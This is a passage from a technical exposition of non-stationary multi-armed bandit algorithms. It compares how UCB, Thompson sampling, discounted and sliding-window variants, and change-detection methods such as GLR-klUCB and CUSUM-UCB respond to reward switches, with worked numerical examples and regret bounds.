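UCB1, with the smaller bonus $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n)}$, was the best method at first and reacted very quickly when arm 3 improved. After arm 3 got worse again, UCB1 took a very long time to return to arm 1.

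The difference comes from how many pulls each average includes. By round 3,000, UCB1 would have pulled arm 3 about 210 times, because its gap of 0.1 is small, and would still be trying it about once every 40 rounds. The first success after the jump raises arm 3's average by about 0.003 and lowers its bonus by a tenth as much, so the player pulls it again and soon sees more successes.

By round 5,000, arm 3 also has nearly 2,000 rewards from its good period, and its average is about 0.85. At its new mean of 0.4, it would need about 7,600 more pulls to bring that average down to arm 1's 0.5, but only 5,000 rounds remain. Arm 1's bonus adds little because arm 1 already has about 2,700 old pulls.

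In this example, the outdated average hurt UCB1's performance far more than trying arm 3 too rarely did. With a larger reward gap before the first switch, UCB1 would have tried arm 3 less often, and its first reaction would probably have been slower.

### How UCB can lock onto the wrong arm

Mendelson and Tadmor use "belief inertia" for the way rewards from before a switch slow a method's response to it. They show that it can make UCB lose an amount proportional to T after a single switch, worse than the order of T/log T in the general bound.

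Their construction has K arms with deterministic rewards. At first every arm gives a reward of 0. All the averages are then equal, so UCB always pulls the arm with the fewest pulls, and after Kc rounds it has pulled each arm exactly c times. The reward then changes to 1 for arm 1 and to a small value s for every other arm. The indices are tied, so if UCB breaks ties at random, it picks one of the arms with reward s with probability 1 − 1/K.

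Suppose UCB pulls a poor arm and receives a small reward. The reward raises that arm's average above 0, while the extra pull reduces its bonus. If the average rises by more than the bonus falls, the poor arm has the highest index and UCB pulls it again. The other arms' indices don't change because UCB has no new rewards from them.

To see when this continues, let $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln T/c}$ be the bonus of an arm with c pulls, and suppose UCB has pulled the poor arm x times since the switch. With $u=\sqrt{c/(c+x)}$, its average is $s(1-u^2)$ and its bonus is $\beta u$. Its index is therefore higher than the others when

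$$s(1-u^2)+\beta u>\beta,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad s(1+u)>\beta.$$

Take K = 2, T = 10,000, c = 600 and s = 0.175. Then β is 0.1752. Over the remaining 8,800 rounds u never falls below 0.25, so s(1 + u) is always at least 0.218 and the condition holds throughout. With probability 1/2, UCB pulls the poor arm in every remaining round, losing 0.825 each time. Its expected regret is at least

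$$\tfrac12\times8{,}800\times0.825=3{,}630.$$

UCB had pulled the good arm 600 times before the switch, as often as the other arm. Those pulls made the good arm's bonus so small that a reward of 0.175 on the other arm was enough to keep UCB from discovering the good arm's reward of 1.

Mendelson and Tadmor prove that worst-case regret exceeds 0.3(1 − 1/K)T for every T above 32K ln T. They extend the result to the version of UCB1 that uses ln t instead of ln T. In that version, an ignored arm's bonus grows, but too slowly for the algorithm to return to that arm within T rounds.

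Random exploration at a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem either. The ε-greedy method pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the highest average reward. In Mendelson and Tadmor's example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 0 for about half the game and then 1. To bring arm 2's average up to 0.5, the player must collect as many ones after the switch as zeros before it, but raising ε increases both numbers. With probability at least 1/2, the player doesn't collect enough ones through random exploration in a period as long as the one before the switch. The worst-case regret is at least T/8 for every choice of ε.

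### Whether Thompson sampling would escape

Mendelson and Tadmor prove nothing about Thompson sampling, so its performance on their UCB example needs a separate calculation. Its randomness helps there. With uniform priors and two arms that always pay 0, it also divides its pulls almost evenly, so after 1,200 rounds both posteriors are close to Beta(1, 601). In the next round it pulls the good arm with probability about 1/2, and a success raises the chance of pulling that arm again to about 3/4.

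If the player starts with the poor arm, a pull counts as a success with probability only 0.175, and after a failure the player is still almost equally likely to choose either arm next. A rough calculation gives a 97% chance that the player tries the good arm within ten rounds.

The player isn't certain to leave the poor arm, because each success on it roughly halves the chance of trying the good one. In about 1.5% of runs, the player would have several early successes on the poor arm and never try the good one. Those runs would add only about 100 to expected regret, compared with about 3,600 for UCB. In a few other runs, the player would try the good arm once or twice and then abandon it.

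A different example is much harder for Thompson sampling. Suppose the player knows that arm A has mean 0.5, while arm B, which starts with a uniform prior, pays 0 every time. After k failures, the chance that B's draw exceeds 0.5 is

$$p=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k+1},$$

and the expected wait until the next pull of B is 1/p rounds. In each round, the player pulls B with probability p, and another failure then doubles the wait, adding 1/p to it. The expected wait therefore grows by exactly one round per round on average. It starts at 2, so after 5,000 rounds its average is 5,002.

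If B starts to pay 1 at that point, then in about three runs out of ten the player would never pull it during the next 5,000 rounds. The player loses 2,500 in each of those runs, and together they add about 780 to expected regret. With ten times as many rounds before and after the switch, the player would miss the change about as often and lose ten times as much.

This calculation suggests that Thompson sampling, like UCB, can have regret proportional to T after one switch. It covers a simplified case in which A's mean is known, whereas the bound of order T/log T rests on published theorems. UCB1 would do better on this example. It would have pulled B about 55 times by round 5,000 and would be returning to it roughly every 470 rounds, so it would lose no more than about 240 in reward before it found that B had improved.

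## Making each method forget old rewards

A player can limit the damage from a switch by giving old rewards less weight. Discounting multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, in each round, so a reward from $s$ rounds ago has weight $\gamma^s$. A sliding window keeps the last $\tau$ rounds at full weight and drops everything older.

When arm A's mean falls from 0.6 to 0.1, a player that remembers its full history needs 1.5 new pulls of A for every old one before A's average falls to arm B's 0.3. If nearly all the data in memory come from A, a window of 430 rounds limits the new pulls needed to 258, and a discount factor of 0.9965 limits them to 259, however long the player pulled A before the switch.

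### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines analysed it and added the sliding-window version. For rewards between 0 and 1, discounted UCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar X_t(\gamma,i)+2\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln n_t(\gamma)}{N_t(\gamma,i)}},\qquad N_t(\gamma,i)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-s}\,\mathbf 1\{I_s=i\}.$$

Here $N_t(\gamma,i)$ is the discounted number of pulls of arm i, $\bar X_t(\gamma,i)$ is the average of its rewards weighted by the same discounts, $n_t(\gamma)$ is the sum of the discounted counts over all arms, and ξ sets the size of the bonus. The total $n_t(\gamma)$ never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which acts as the memory length.

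Sliding-window UCB uses the index

$$\bar X_t(\tau,i)+\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln\min\{t,\tau\}}{N_t(\tau,i)}},$$

where the average and the count cover only the last τ rounds. Its bonus lacks the factor of 2, for a reason that comes from the analysis of discounted averages.

### Noise and bias in a discounted average

The error of a discounted average consists of random noise and bias from outdated means. Let $S_t$ be the discounted sum of an arm's rewards and $M_t$ the same sum with each reward replaced by its mean at the time. The error then splits into

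$$\frac{S_t}{N_t}-\mu_t=\underbrace{\frac{S_t-M_t}{N_t}}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{M_t}{N_t}-\mu_t}_{\text{bias}}.$$

For the noise, Garivier and Moulines proved that for all positive δ and η,

$$P\left(\frac{S_t-M_t}{\sqrt{N_t(\gamma^2)}}>\delta\right)\le\left\lceil\frac{\ln n_t(\gamma)}{\ln(1+\eta)}\right\rceil e^{-2\delta^2(1-\eta^2/16)}.$$

The denominator contains the sum of the squared weights because the variance of a weighted sum depends on the squares of its weights. The proof uses the same kind of martingale and slicing argument as the later proof for KL-UCB, slicing over the possible values of $N_t(\gamma^2)$.

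If the player chose in advance which rounds to pull the arm, Hoeffding's inequality would give the bound $e^{-2\delta^2}$. With η = 0.3, the bound for a random number of pulls is about $4\ln n_t(\gamma)\,e^{-1.99\delta^2}$. For γ = 0.9965, the extra factor $4\ln n_t(\gamma)$ is about 23. Some extra factor is unavoidable because, for any δ, a player could time the pulls so that the deviation exceeds δ with probability approaching 1.

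When ξ is above 1/2, the chance that the noise error exceeds half of the discounted bonus stays near $1/n_t(\gamma)$, up to a logarithmic factor. This chance stops shrinking once the memory is full, because $n_t(\gamma)$ stops growing, so the player never becomes as confident as a UCB1 player does late in a long game.

The other half of the bonus covers bias. A window has no bias once τ rounds have passed since the last switch, because every reward in it then comes from the current means. Under discounting, old rewards never disappear completely. Garivier and Moulines showed that the bias is at most half the bonus once

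$$D(\gamma)=\frac{\ln\big((1-\gamma)\,\xi\ln n_K(\gamma)\big)}{\ln\gamma}$$

rounds have passed. With two arms, γ = 0.9965 and ξ close to 1/2, that is about 1,900 rounds, and the proof counts all of them as potentially lost.

### Fixed-gap bounds and tuning

Let $\tilde N_i(T)$ be the number of times the player pulls arm i when it is not the best arm, and let $\Delta_i$ be its smallest gap in those rounds. For sliding-window UCB with ξ above 1/2, Garivier and Moulines proved

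$$\mathbb E[\tilde N_i(T)]\le C(\tau)\,\frac{T\ln\tau}{\tau}+\tau\,\Upsilon_T+\ln^2\tau,$$

where C(τ) is close to $4\xi/\Delta_i^2$ plus a constant for large τ. The first term is the cost of relearning. The game contains T/τ windows, and in each one the player needs roughly $\ln\tau/\Delta_i^2$ pulls to establish again that arm i is worse. The second term allows τ bad rounds after each switch.

The bound for discounted UCB has the same structure, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of τ:

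$$\mathbb E[\tilde N_i(T)]\le b_\gamma\,T(1-\gamma)\ln\frac1{1-\gamma}+c_\gamma\,\frac{\Upsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{1-\gamma}.$$

As γ approaches 1, $c_\gamma$ approaches 1 and $b_\gamma$ approaches $16e\xi/\Delta_i^2$ plus a constant. A longer memory reduces the first term and increases the second. If the player knows T and the number of switches, the recommended settings are

$$\tau=2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{\Upsilon_T}},\qquad \gamma=1-\frac14\sqrt{\frac{\Upsilon_T}{T}}.$$

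For T = 10,000 and two switches, the window is $2\sqrt{10{,}000\times9.21/2}$, or about 430 rounds. The discount factor is $1-\tfrac14\sqrt{0.0002}$, or about 0.9965, which gives a memory of 283 rounds and halves a reward's weight every 196 rounds.

With fixed gaps, regret is then of order $\sqrt{\Upsilon_T T\ln T}$ for the window and $\sqrt{\Upsilon_T T}\,\ln T$ for the discount. Both are close to the $\sqrt T$ lower bound, but the constants are large. For a gap of 0.3 and ξ = 0.6, the windowed bound allows about 5,100 wrong pulls in 10,000 rounds, and the discounted bound allows more than 10,000.

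The formulas are therefore only a starting point. For a simulation with 10,000 rounds and two switches, Garivier and Moulines chose a window of about 1,214 and a discount factor of 0.9975, which both give a longer memory than the formulas do. One weakness of the formula for τ is that it omits the gap. For a gap of 0.3, the full bound is smallest at a window of 800 to 900 rounds, and smaller gaps need even longer windows.

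If switches occur at a steady rate r, the settings become $\tau=2\sqrt{\ln(1/r)/r}$ and $\gamma=1-\sqrt r/4$, which don't depend on T. At one switch per 100 rounds, the window is 43 rounds and the discount factor is 0.975. Regret then grows in proportion to T, because the player has to relearn the arms after every switch.

All these settings require some idea of how much the means will change. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, found that when rewards have no noise, a single policy that must cope with every amount of change can do worse by a factor of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$ than policies told the amount in advance. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 8 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

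### Discounted and sliding-window Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can use the same two kinds of memory. In Raj and Kalyani's discounted version, the player draws a value for each arm $i$ from Beta($S_i+\alpha_0$, $F_i+\beta_0$), where $S_i$ and $F_i$ are discounted counts of the arm's successes and failures. After each pull, the player multiplies every arm's $S_i$ and $F_i$ by γ, then adds one to the pulled arm's success or failure count.

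The player discounts the data but leaves the prior parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ alone. With $\alpha_0=\beta_0=\gamma=1$, the procedure is ordinary Thompson sampling.

Trovò, Paladino and colleagues proposed the windowed version in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2020). For each arm, the player counts only the successes and failures of the last τ rounds, adds one to each count, and draws from the resulting Beta distribution. An arm with no pulls in the window has a uniform posterior.

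Under both procedures, the player behaves as if the means were fixed and the older data were weak or missing. Neither procedure uses a probability of a switch.

### What the analyses guarantee

Raj and Kalyani derived an exact formula for the chance of pulling the worse of two arms, but they proved no regret bound. The formula also works when discounting makes the counts fractional.

Trovò and colleagues gave regret bounds for windowed Thompson sampling with abrupt changes, smooth changes and a mixture of both. Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023) report in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that the bound for abrupt changes is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of switches grows like $T^\alpha$. But Fiandri and colleagues later found errors in parts of the original proof and supplied a new analysis, which is safer to rely on.

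Their analysis covers means that change in any way. A round is learnable if the current best arm's lowest mean over the previous τ rounds is above every other arm's highest mean over the same rounds. Let $F_\tau$ be the set of remaining rounds and $\Delta_\tau$ the smallest such difference in the learnable ones. For Bernoulli rewards and uniform priors, the expected number of wrong pulls of any arm is at most of order

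$$|F_\tau|+\frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta_\tau^2\,\tau}.$$

Each switch makes at most τ rounds unlearnable, so the bound has the same form as the one for sliding-window UCB. Some switches add no unlearnable rounds to the bound. For example, if the best arm falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the other rises from 0.3 to 0.5, every round remains learnable with a difference of at least 0.2.

Fiandri and colleagues proved a similar result for a version with normal posteriors, which suits rewards whose noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The player must make the posteriors wide enough for the noise and pull any arm that has no data in the window. The bound has an extra term of order T/τ, roughly the reward lost by making one forced pull per window.

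For discounting, Qi and colleagues used normal draws centred on each arm's discounted average, with standard deviation

$$\min\left\{\frac1{\sqrt{N_t(\gamma,i)}},\ \sigma_{\max}\right\}.$$

The rewards can have any distribution between 0 and 1, and switches can be of any size. With B stretches of constant means and $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B/T}$, the bound on the number of wrong pulls is of order $\sqrt{BT}\,\ln^2T$ when the smallest gap is held fixed. For 10,000 rounds and two switches, this $\gamma$ gives a memory of 58 rounds, a fifth as long as discounted UCB's.

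The theorem's regret bound includes the constant $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and a factor of $1/\Delta^2$, so the bound exceeds the number of rounds in any realistic game. The theorem shows how fast regret grows, but a player can't use it to justify choosing a memory of 58 rounds over one of 283.

### An arm left unpulled

Forgetting makes both Thompson sampling and UCB return to a neglected arm, but only UCB limits how long this takes. Under sliding-window UCB, an arm's bonus grows as its old pulls leave the window. When none are left, the bonus is infinite and the player must pull the arm. With two arms and a window of τ = 430 rounds, no arm goes unpulled for more than 430 rounds. Under discounted UCB with γ = 0.9965, the bonus of an unpulled arm doubles every 391 rounds. With ξ = 1/2, the player would return to that arm within about 1,000 rounds even if it had always failed and the other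 had always succeeded.

Under discounted Thompson sampling, the player becomes more likely to pull an arm the longer it goes unpulled, but is never certain to pull it. In the running example, arm B has 6 successes in 20 pulls. Suppose the player knows that A's mean is 0.6. With a uniform prior and γ = 0.9965, B's posterior changes as follows while the player pulls A.

| Rounds since B's last pull | B's posterior | Posterior mean of B | Chance of pulling B in the next round |
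|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(7, 15) | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| 196 | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 2.9% |
| 391 | Beta(2.5, 4.5) | 0.36 | 9% |
| 1,000 | Beta(1.17, 1.41) | 0.46 | 32% |
| No limit | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 40% |

Raj and Kalyani describe the mean of an unpulled arm as almost constant, which holds while the data outweigh the prior. Here the mean eventually rises from 0.32 to 0.50, so the player returns to B partly because they are less sure about it and partly because they now expect a higher reward from it than before.

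With fixed means and a full history, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but with forgetting it determines how often the player checks neglected arms for the rest of the game. If the player had used a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 0.1, the chance of pulling a long-neglected B would level off at $0.4^9$, or about 1 in 3,800 per round. With a Beta(9, 1) prior, it would level off at 99%.

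A short memory also makes the prior important for arms the player has just pulled. In one test where the best arm changed every 50 rounds, Raj and Kalyani used γ = 0.6. At that setting, the discounted data never count for more than 2.5 pulls, while the uniform prior counts for two. Even after a long run of successes on one arm, the player would have only a 54% chance of choosing it over three long-neglected arms.

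In the version by Qi and colleagues, by contrast, an unpulled arm keeps its old average indefinitely and only its spread grows, up to a cap $\sigma_{\max}$ that prevents wild draws and takes over the role of the prior. They recommend a cap between a fifth and a third of the highest possible mean. With a cap of 0.2, an arm whose old average is 0.3 would have at most a 6.7% chance of beating a known mean of 0.6. But if its old average were 0 and the other arm's mean were 0.9, the player would pull it about once in 290,000 rounds, so the cap can lead the player to abandon an arm almost permanently.

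### Why no window is safe for sliding-window UCB

Mendelson and Tadmor proved a regret lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for sliding-window UCB with any window, even when there is at most one switch. Other methods, such as EXP3.S, a version of the randomised method EXP3 adapted to switches, can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ on the same problems.

The proof uses two problems with deterministic rewards, one where short windows perform poorly and one where long windows do. It sets ξ = 2 in the bonus.

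In the problem for short windows, arm 1 always gives a small reward Δ and the other arms always give 0. If less than 15% of the pulls in a full window were of inferior arms, arm 1 would have a small bonus, and at least one inferior arm would have so few pulls that its bonus exceeded arm 1's by more than Δ. The player would then not pull arm 1. So whenever the player pulls arm 1 after a full window, at least 15% of the pulls in that window were of inferior arms.

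Each inferior pull can count towards at most τ later windows, so the player needs a steady supply of them. Over the whole game, they make up at least 3/23 of the T − τ rounds after the window first fills. The largest gap for which the argument works is about

$$\Delta=1.5\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln\tau}{\tau}}.$$

With two arms, T = 10,000 and a window of τ = 430, the gap is 0.25, and the player pulls the inferior arm at least 1,248 times and loses at least 314 in reward. In general the loss is of order $T\sqrt{K\ln\tau/\tau}$, so a longer window reduces it.

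The bandit problem used for long windows adapts the one that kept full-history UCB pulling a poor arm. The rewards switch after c pulls of each arm, where c is about 2.75 ln τ. The poor arms then give a reward of $\sqrt{2\ln\tau/c}$, or about 0.85, while the best arm gives 1. A player who starts with a poor arm can leave it only when the old zeros begin to drop out of the window. The expected loss is more than τ/42 if the window is long enough to contain the opening phase.

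The worst case is whichever problem is more harmful for the chosen window. With two arms and T = 1,000,000, the proof gives these minimum losses:

| Window | Small gap, no switch | One switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,300 | 24 |
| 7,434, from the formula for one switch | 5,100 | 177 |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 550 | 23,800 |

The two losses are equal at a window of about 76,000 rounds, where each is around 1,800. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one loss grows like $T/\sqrt\tau$ and the other like $\tau$, so they balance when $\tau$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is then also of order $T^{2/3}$.

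The fixed-gap bound still holds, but it includes regret of order $T\ln\tau/(\Delta\tau)$ for relearning each inferior arm. At a fixed gap, a window near $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ keeps this regret near $\sqrt T$. If an adversary chooses $\Delta$ close to $\sqrt{\ln\tau/\tau}$, it grows to $T\sqrt{\ln\tau/\tau}$, which is of order $T^{3/4}$ at that window, up to logarithms. A player who expects small gaps and few switches should therefore use a longer window than the standard formula gives.

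The theorem describes how loss grows over very long horizons. Garivier and Moulines quote an explicit upper bound for EXP3.S. With two arms and one switch, the guaranteed loss of sliding-window UCB exceeds that bound only after more than a trillion rounds. The constants in both bounds are loose, so the true crossing could come much earlier, but the theorem is no reason to avoid sliding-window UCB in a game of 10,000 rounds.

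Mendelson and Tadmor proved no such result for windowed Thompson sampling, and their proof does not carry over, because it relies on comparisons between indices that random draws would disturb. But rough calculations suggest a similar conflict. An average of τ rewards has a random error of about $1/\sqrt\tau$, so the player would often choose wrongly between arms separated by a gap of that size, losing about $T/\sqrt\tau$ over the game. After a switch, the player can keep avoiding an improved arm until its old failures leave the window, which loses an amount of order τ. The upper bound by Fiandri and colleagues contains $1/\Delta_\tau^2$, so it doesn't rule out a rate of $T^{2/3}$ either.

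### Signs of a window that is too short or too long

The next table shows the trade-off for sliding-window UCB with ξ = 1/2 and means of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The middle columns are calculated as if each arm's average equaled its true mean. The switch lowers A's mean from 0.6 to 0.1, and the table gives the loss from then until A's average falls to B's, ignoring the bonuses.

| Window | Share of pulls on B with no switch | Loss over 10,000 rounds with no switch | Loss after one switch | Total with two such switches |
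|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9% | 326 | 12 | 350 |
| 430 | 4.7% | 142 | 52 | 245 |
| 2,000 | 1.6% | 48 | 240 | 530 |

Over 10,000 rounds without a switch, a full-history player with the same bonus would pull B only about 45 times and lose 13. Discounted UCB with γ = 0.9965 would pull B about 15% of the time and lose 450, mainly because its bonus is doubled.

When the window is too short, the player keeps returning to clearly inferior arms at the same rate, however long the means have been stable. Regret then grows linearly between switches instead of levelling off. More arms make this worse, but the formula for τ doesn't include the number of arms. With nine arms like B and a window of 430, about 38% of all pulls would go to inferior arms.

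When the window is too long, regret is low in stable periods but climbs steeply after each switch, for a time that grows with the window. The player keeps favouring an arm whose latest rewards are well below its average. Comparing the arm's average reward in the newest quarter of the window with its average in the rest can reveal this. If the player has pulled an arm with mean 0.6 throughout a window of 430 rounds, the two averages should differ by less than about 0.11 roughly 95% of the time. Larger differences in many windows suggest that the windows often contain a switch.

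Regret doesn't always vary smoothly with memory, so testing only two or three settings can mislead. In simulations with abrupt changes, Raj and Kalyani were surprised that discounted Thompson sampling had its highest regret at γ = 0.95, worse than with no discounting. The pattern of means repeated every 250 rounds, which may have helped methods that kept their full history, since they could settle on the arm with the best average over a cycle. Tests on a repeating pattern may therefore be a poor guide to how much memory to use when switches don't repeat.

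## Inferring or detecting the switch

Windows and discounts reduce the influence of old rewards at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed. A player can instead use the rewards to judge how much of the record is out of date. With Thompson sampling, the player keeps a probability for each possible time of the last switch. The usual optimistic approach is to run UCB, test each arm's rewards for a change, and restart when a test detects one.

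### Change-Point Thompson Sampling

Mellor and Shapiro called their method Change-Point Thompson Sampling. The player keeps a weight $w_r$ for every run length r, equal to the posterior probability that the last switch was r rounds ago. Under global switching, each round has four steps:

1. Draw a run length r with probability $w_r$.
2. For each arm, draw a mean from the Beta posterior based only on the last r rounds.
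3. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
4. Update the weights and the Beta posteriors with the new reward.

For the update, let $\ell_r$ be the probability that the reward would have had if the run length were r. If the pulled arm's posterior under r is Beta(a, b), then $\ell_r$ is a/(a+b) for a success and b/(a+b) for a failure. With switching rate h, the new weights are

$$w'_{r+1}=\frac{(1-h)\,\ell_r\,w_r}{\sum_s\ell_s w_s},\qquad w'_0=h.$$

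Here h is the probability of a switch, as in Mellor and Shapiro's algorithm. In one equation in their paper, h is instead the probability that a mean stays the same.

In the running example, arm A has 60 successes in 100 pulls and arm B has 6 in 20. Suppose that h = 0.01 and, to simplify the arithmetic, that the player is certain no switch occurred in those 120 rounds. A then fails three times in a row.

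| After | No switch since the 120 rounds | Run length 2 | Run length 1 | Run length 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 99.0% | – | – | 1.0% |
| Second failure | 97.8% | – | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Third failure | 95.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The first failure doesn't change the relative weights of the run lengths, because there is only one at that point. Before the second failure, A's posterior is Beta(61, 42) if nothing has switched and uniform if everything has just switched, so the probability of failure is 0.408 or 0.5. Multiplying these by their weights, 0.99 and 0.01, gives 0.4037 and 0.0050. Normalising and then applying the factor of 0.99 gives 97.8% and 1.2%. Before the third failure, run length 1 already includes one failure, so its probability of another is 2/3 and its weight grows faster.

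Three failures are weak evidence when A's mean is 0.6, but the evidence accumulates. If A kept failing and the player kept pulling it, the weight on "no switch" would fall to 49% after eight failures and 20% after ten. The chance of pulling B would rise from 0.75% at the start to about 4% after three failures and 72% after ten. With the same record, a player who assumed fixed means would pull B only about 2% of the time.

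The weight on run length zero is h after every update, whatever the reward. Every arm has a uniform posterior under that run length, so the player pulls each of the K arms with probability at least h/K. This minimum probability is useful when the global model is wrong and only arm B improves, because arm A's ordinary rewards then keep most of the weight on long run lengths.

In the per-arm version, each arm has its own set of weights, and the player draws a separate run length for each arm. The pulled arm's weights follow the update above. The other arms have no new reward, so $\ell_r$ drops out of their update, and each weight moves up one run length and shrinks by the factor 1 − h. An unpulled arm's posterior therefore drifts towards the uniform prior, whatever rewards the other arms give.

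Mellor and Shapiro also tried a variant that updates only the pulled arm, reasoning that only a change in the apparent best arm matters. It did well in some of their tests, but in the per-arm case it removes the drift, so an arm that looked bad when last pulled looks just as bad after 1,000 rounds without a pull as after one.

### An unknown switching rate and limited memory

The player may not know the switch rate h. With a uniform prior on h, if switches occurred in a of the past t rounds, the probability of a switch in the next round is (a+1)/(t+2). Nine switches in 998 rounds give a probability of 1%. Since the number of past switches is also unknown, the player needs a weight for every pair of run length and switch count, which is about 500,000 weights after 1,000 rounds. In the per-arm version, Mellor and Shapiro learned a separate rate for each arm and found that this made the run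 lengths much less certain. This may be because a rarely pulled arm gives little information about its own rate.

Even when the switch rate h is known, the list of run lengths grows by one every round. Deleting run lengths whose weight falls below a cut-off would save memory, but a cut-off above h would delete run length zero each time it appeared, so the player could never infer a switch.

Mellor and Shapiro used a particle method instead. To keep M run lengths, the player finds the number κ for which $\sum_r\min(1,w_r/\kappa)=M$. The player keeps every run length whose weight is above κ and leaves its weight unchanged. The player keeps each of the others with probability $w_r/\kappa$ and, if it is kept, sets its weight to κ, so its expected weight doesn't change.

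Reducing the last row of the table to two run lengths gives κ = 0.041. The player keeps "no switch" and randomly chooses one of the other three run lengths to keep with it, either 2 (47% probability), 1 (29%) or 0 (24%).

Mellor and Shapiro proved no regret bound for any of these versions.

### Testing for a change

GLR-klUCB, from *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, combines KL-UCB with a generalised likelihood ratio test. After each pull, the player takes the n rewards from that arm since its last restart and tries every way of splitting them into an earlier and a later part. The test statistic measures how much better two separate means fit the rewards than one:

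$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\left[s\,d(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,d(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of rewards i to j, and d is the same divergence as in KL-UCB. If $G_n$ reaches a threshold $b_n$, the player discards the old rewards, either for every arm (a global restart) or only for the arm that changed (a local one). The threshold that Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues recommend in that paper is

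$$b_n=\ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta},$$

with δ = $1/\sqrt T$ in their experiments.

Suppose T = 10,000, so that δ = 0.01, and arm A fails repeatedly after its 60 successes in 100 pulls. After ten failures, the pooled average is 60/110, or 0.545. Splitting at pull 100 gives

$$G_{110}=100\,d(0.6,\,0.545)+10\,d(0,\,0.545)=0.6+7.9=8.5,$$

provided no other split does better. The threshold is 11.7, so nothing happens. The alarm comes at the fifteenth failure, when the statistic is 12.3. Without a restart, it would take 100 failures to bring A's average down to B's.

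The recommended threshold has not been proven for this test. Besson and colleagues proved that a different threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below δ. That threshold is about 42 at n = 110, and A would have to fail about 70 times in a row to reach it. The proof in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025), which covers a version of the test for normal distributions, shows why the proven threshold is higher than necessary. The pooled average is the single value that fits the two parts best, so replacing it with the true mean can only increase the sum. A false alarm therefore requires the average of at least one part to be so far from the true mean that its term alone exceeds half the threshold. The proof has to rule this out for every split at every time.

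Two earlier methods use simpler tests. In Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, the player averages an arm's first M rewards to get $\hat u$ and then keeps two running sums. For each later reward y, the sum that looks for a fall becomes

$$g^-\leftarrow\max(0,\ g^-+\hat u-y-\varepsilon),$$

and the other looks for a rise in the same way. Without a change the sums tend to drift down to zero. Once the mean has moved by more than ε, one of them climbs until it crosses a threshold. This is the CUSUM test, and the method is CUSUM-UCB.

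*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) introduces M-UCB. The algorithm splits an arm's last $w$ rewards into two halves and signals a change if their totals differ by more than $\sqrt{w\ln(2KT^2)/2}$.

The next table shows how the three tests apply when A's mean falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after 100 pulls, with T = 10,000 and two switches. The figures are for rewards that match their expected values.

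| Method | Settings | New pulls of A before an alarm | What restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLR-klUCB | δ = 0.01 | 27 | All arms, or only A |
| CUSUM-UCB | M = 100, ε = 0.1, threshold ln 5,000 | 22 | Only A |
| M-UCB | w = 200 | 100 | All arms |

A player comparing full-history averages would need 150 new pulls. The figures don't rank the tests, since the settings give different rates of false alarm, but they show what each setting controls. M-UCB can't raise an alarm until its window is full, and with w = 100 it would typically miss this change, because a difference of 0.5 over 50 rewards is too small to cross the threshold. CUSUM-UCB could instead raise repeated false alarms. An average of 100 rewards has a standard error of about 0.05, so with ε = 0.05 an unlucky starting average could cancel the downward drift.

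### Forced exploration

A test can detect a change only in an arm that the player pulls. With means of 0.6 and 0.3, KL-UCB would pull B about once every 1,800 rounds around round 10,000, so B could improve and remain untested for most of the game. All three methods therefore pull every arm at a minimum rate, regardless of the indices. GLR-klUCB and M-UCB make these pulls on a fixed schedule, while CUSUM-UCB makes them at random.

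If a fraction α of all rounds goes to forced pulls, each arm gets one about every K/α rounds. A test needs a number of rewards of order ln T, so detection takes about (K/α) ln T rounds. Over the whole game, forced pulls lose about αT and late detection loses about $\Upsilon_T(K/\alpha)\ln T$. Making the two equal gives

$$\alpha\approx\sqrt{\frac{K\,\Upsilon_T\ln T}{T}},$$

where $\Upsilon_T$ is the number of switches. GLR-klUCB avoids having to know that number by using $\alpha_k=\alpha_0\sqrt{kK\ln T/T}$ after k − 1 restarts, so that the rate rises with each detected change. With $\alpha_0=1$, two arms and 10,000 rounds, the player at first makes a forced pull of each arm every 47 rounds. If nothing changes, the forced pulls of B lose about 64 in total.

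Forcing that many pulls adds a lot of regret, and forcing far fewer worked better in experiments. On random problems with five arms and 20,000 rounds, Besson and colleagues cut GLR-klUCB's regret from 611 to 252 by lowering $\alpha_0$ from 1 to 0.1. KL-UCB with no test and no forced pulls had a regret of 515, so at $\alpha_0 = 1$ the test and forced pulls added more regret than they prevented.

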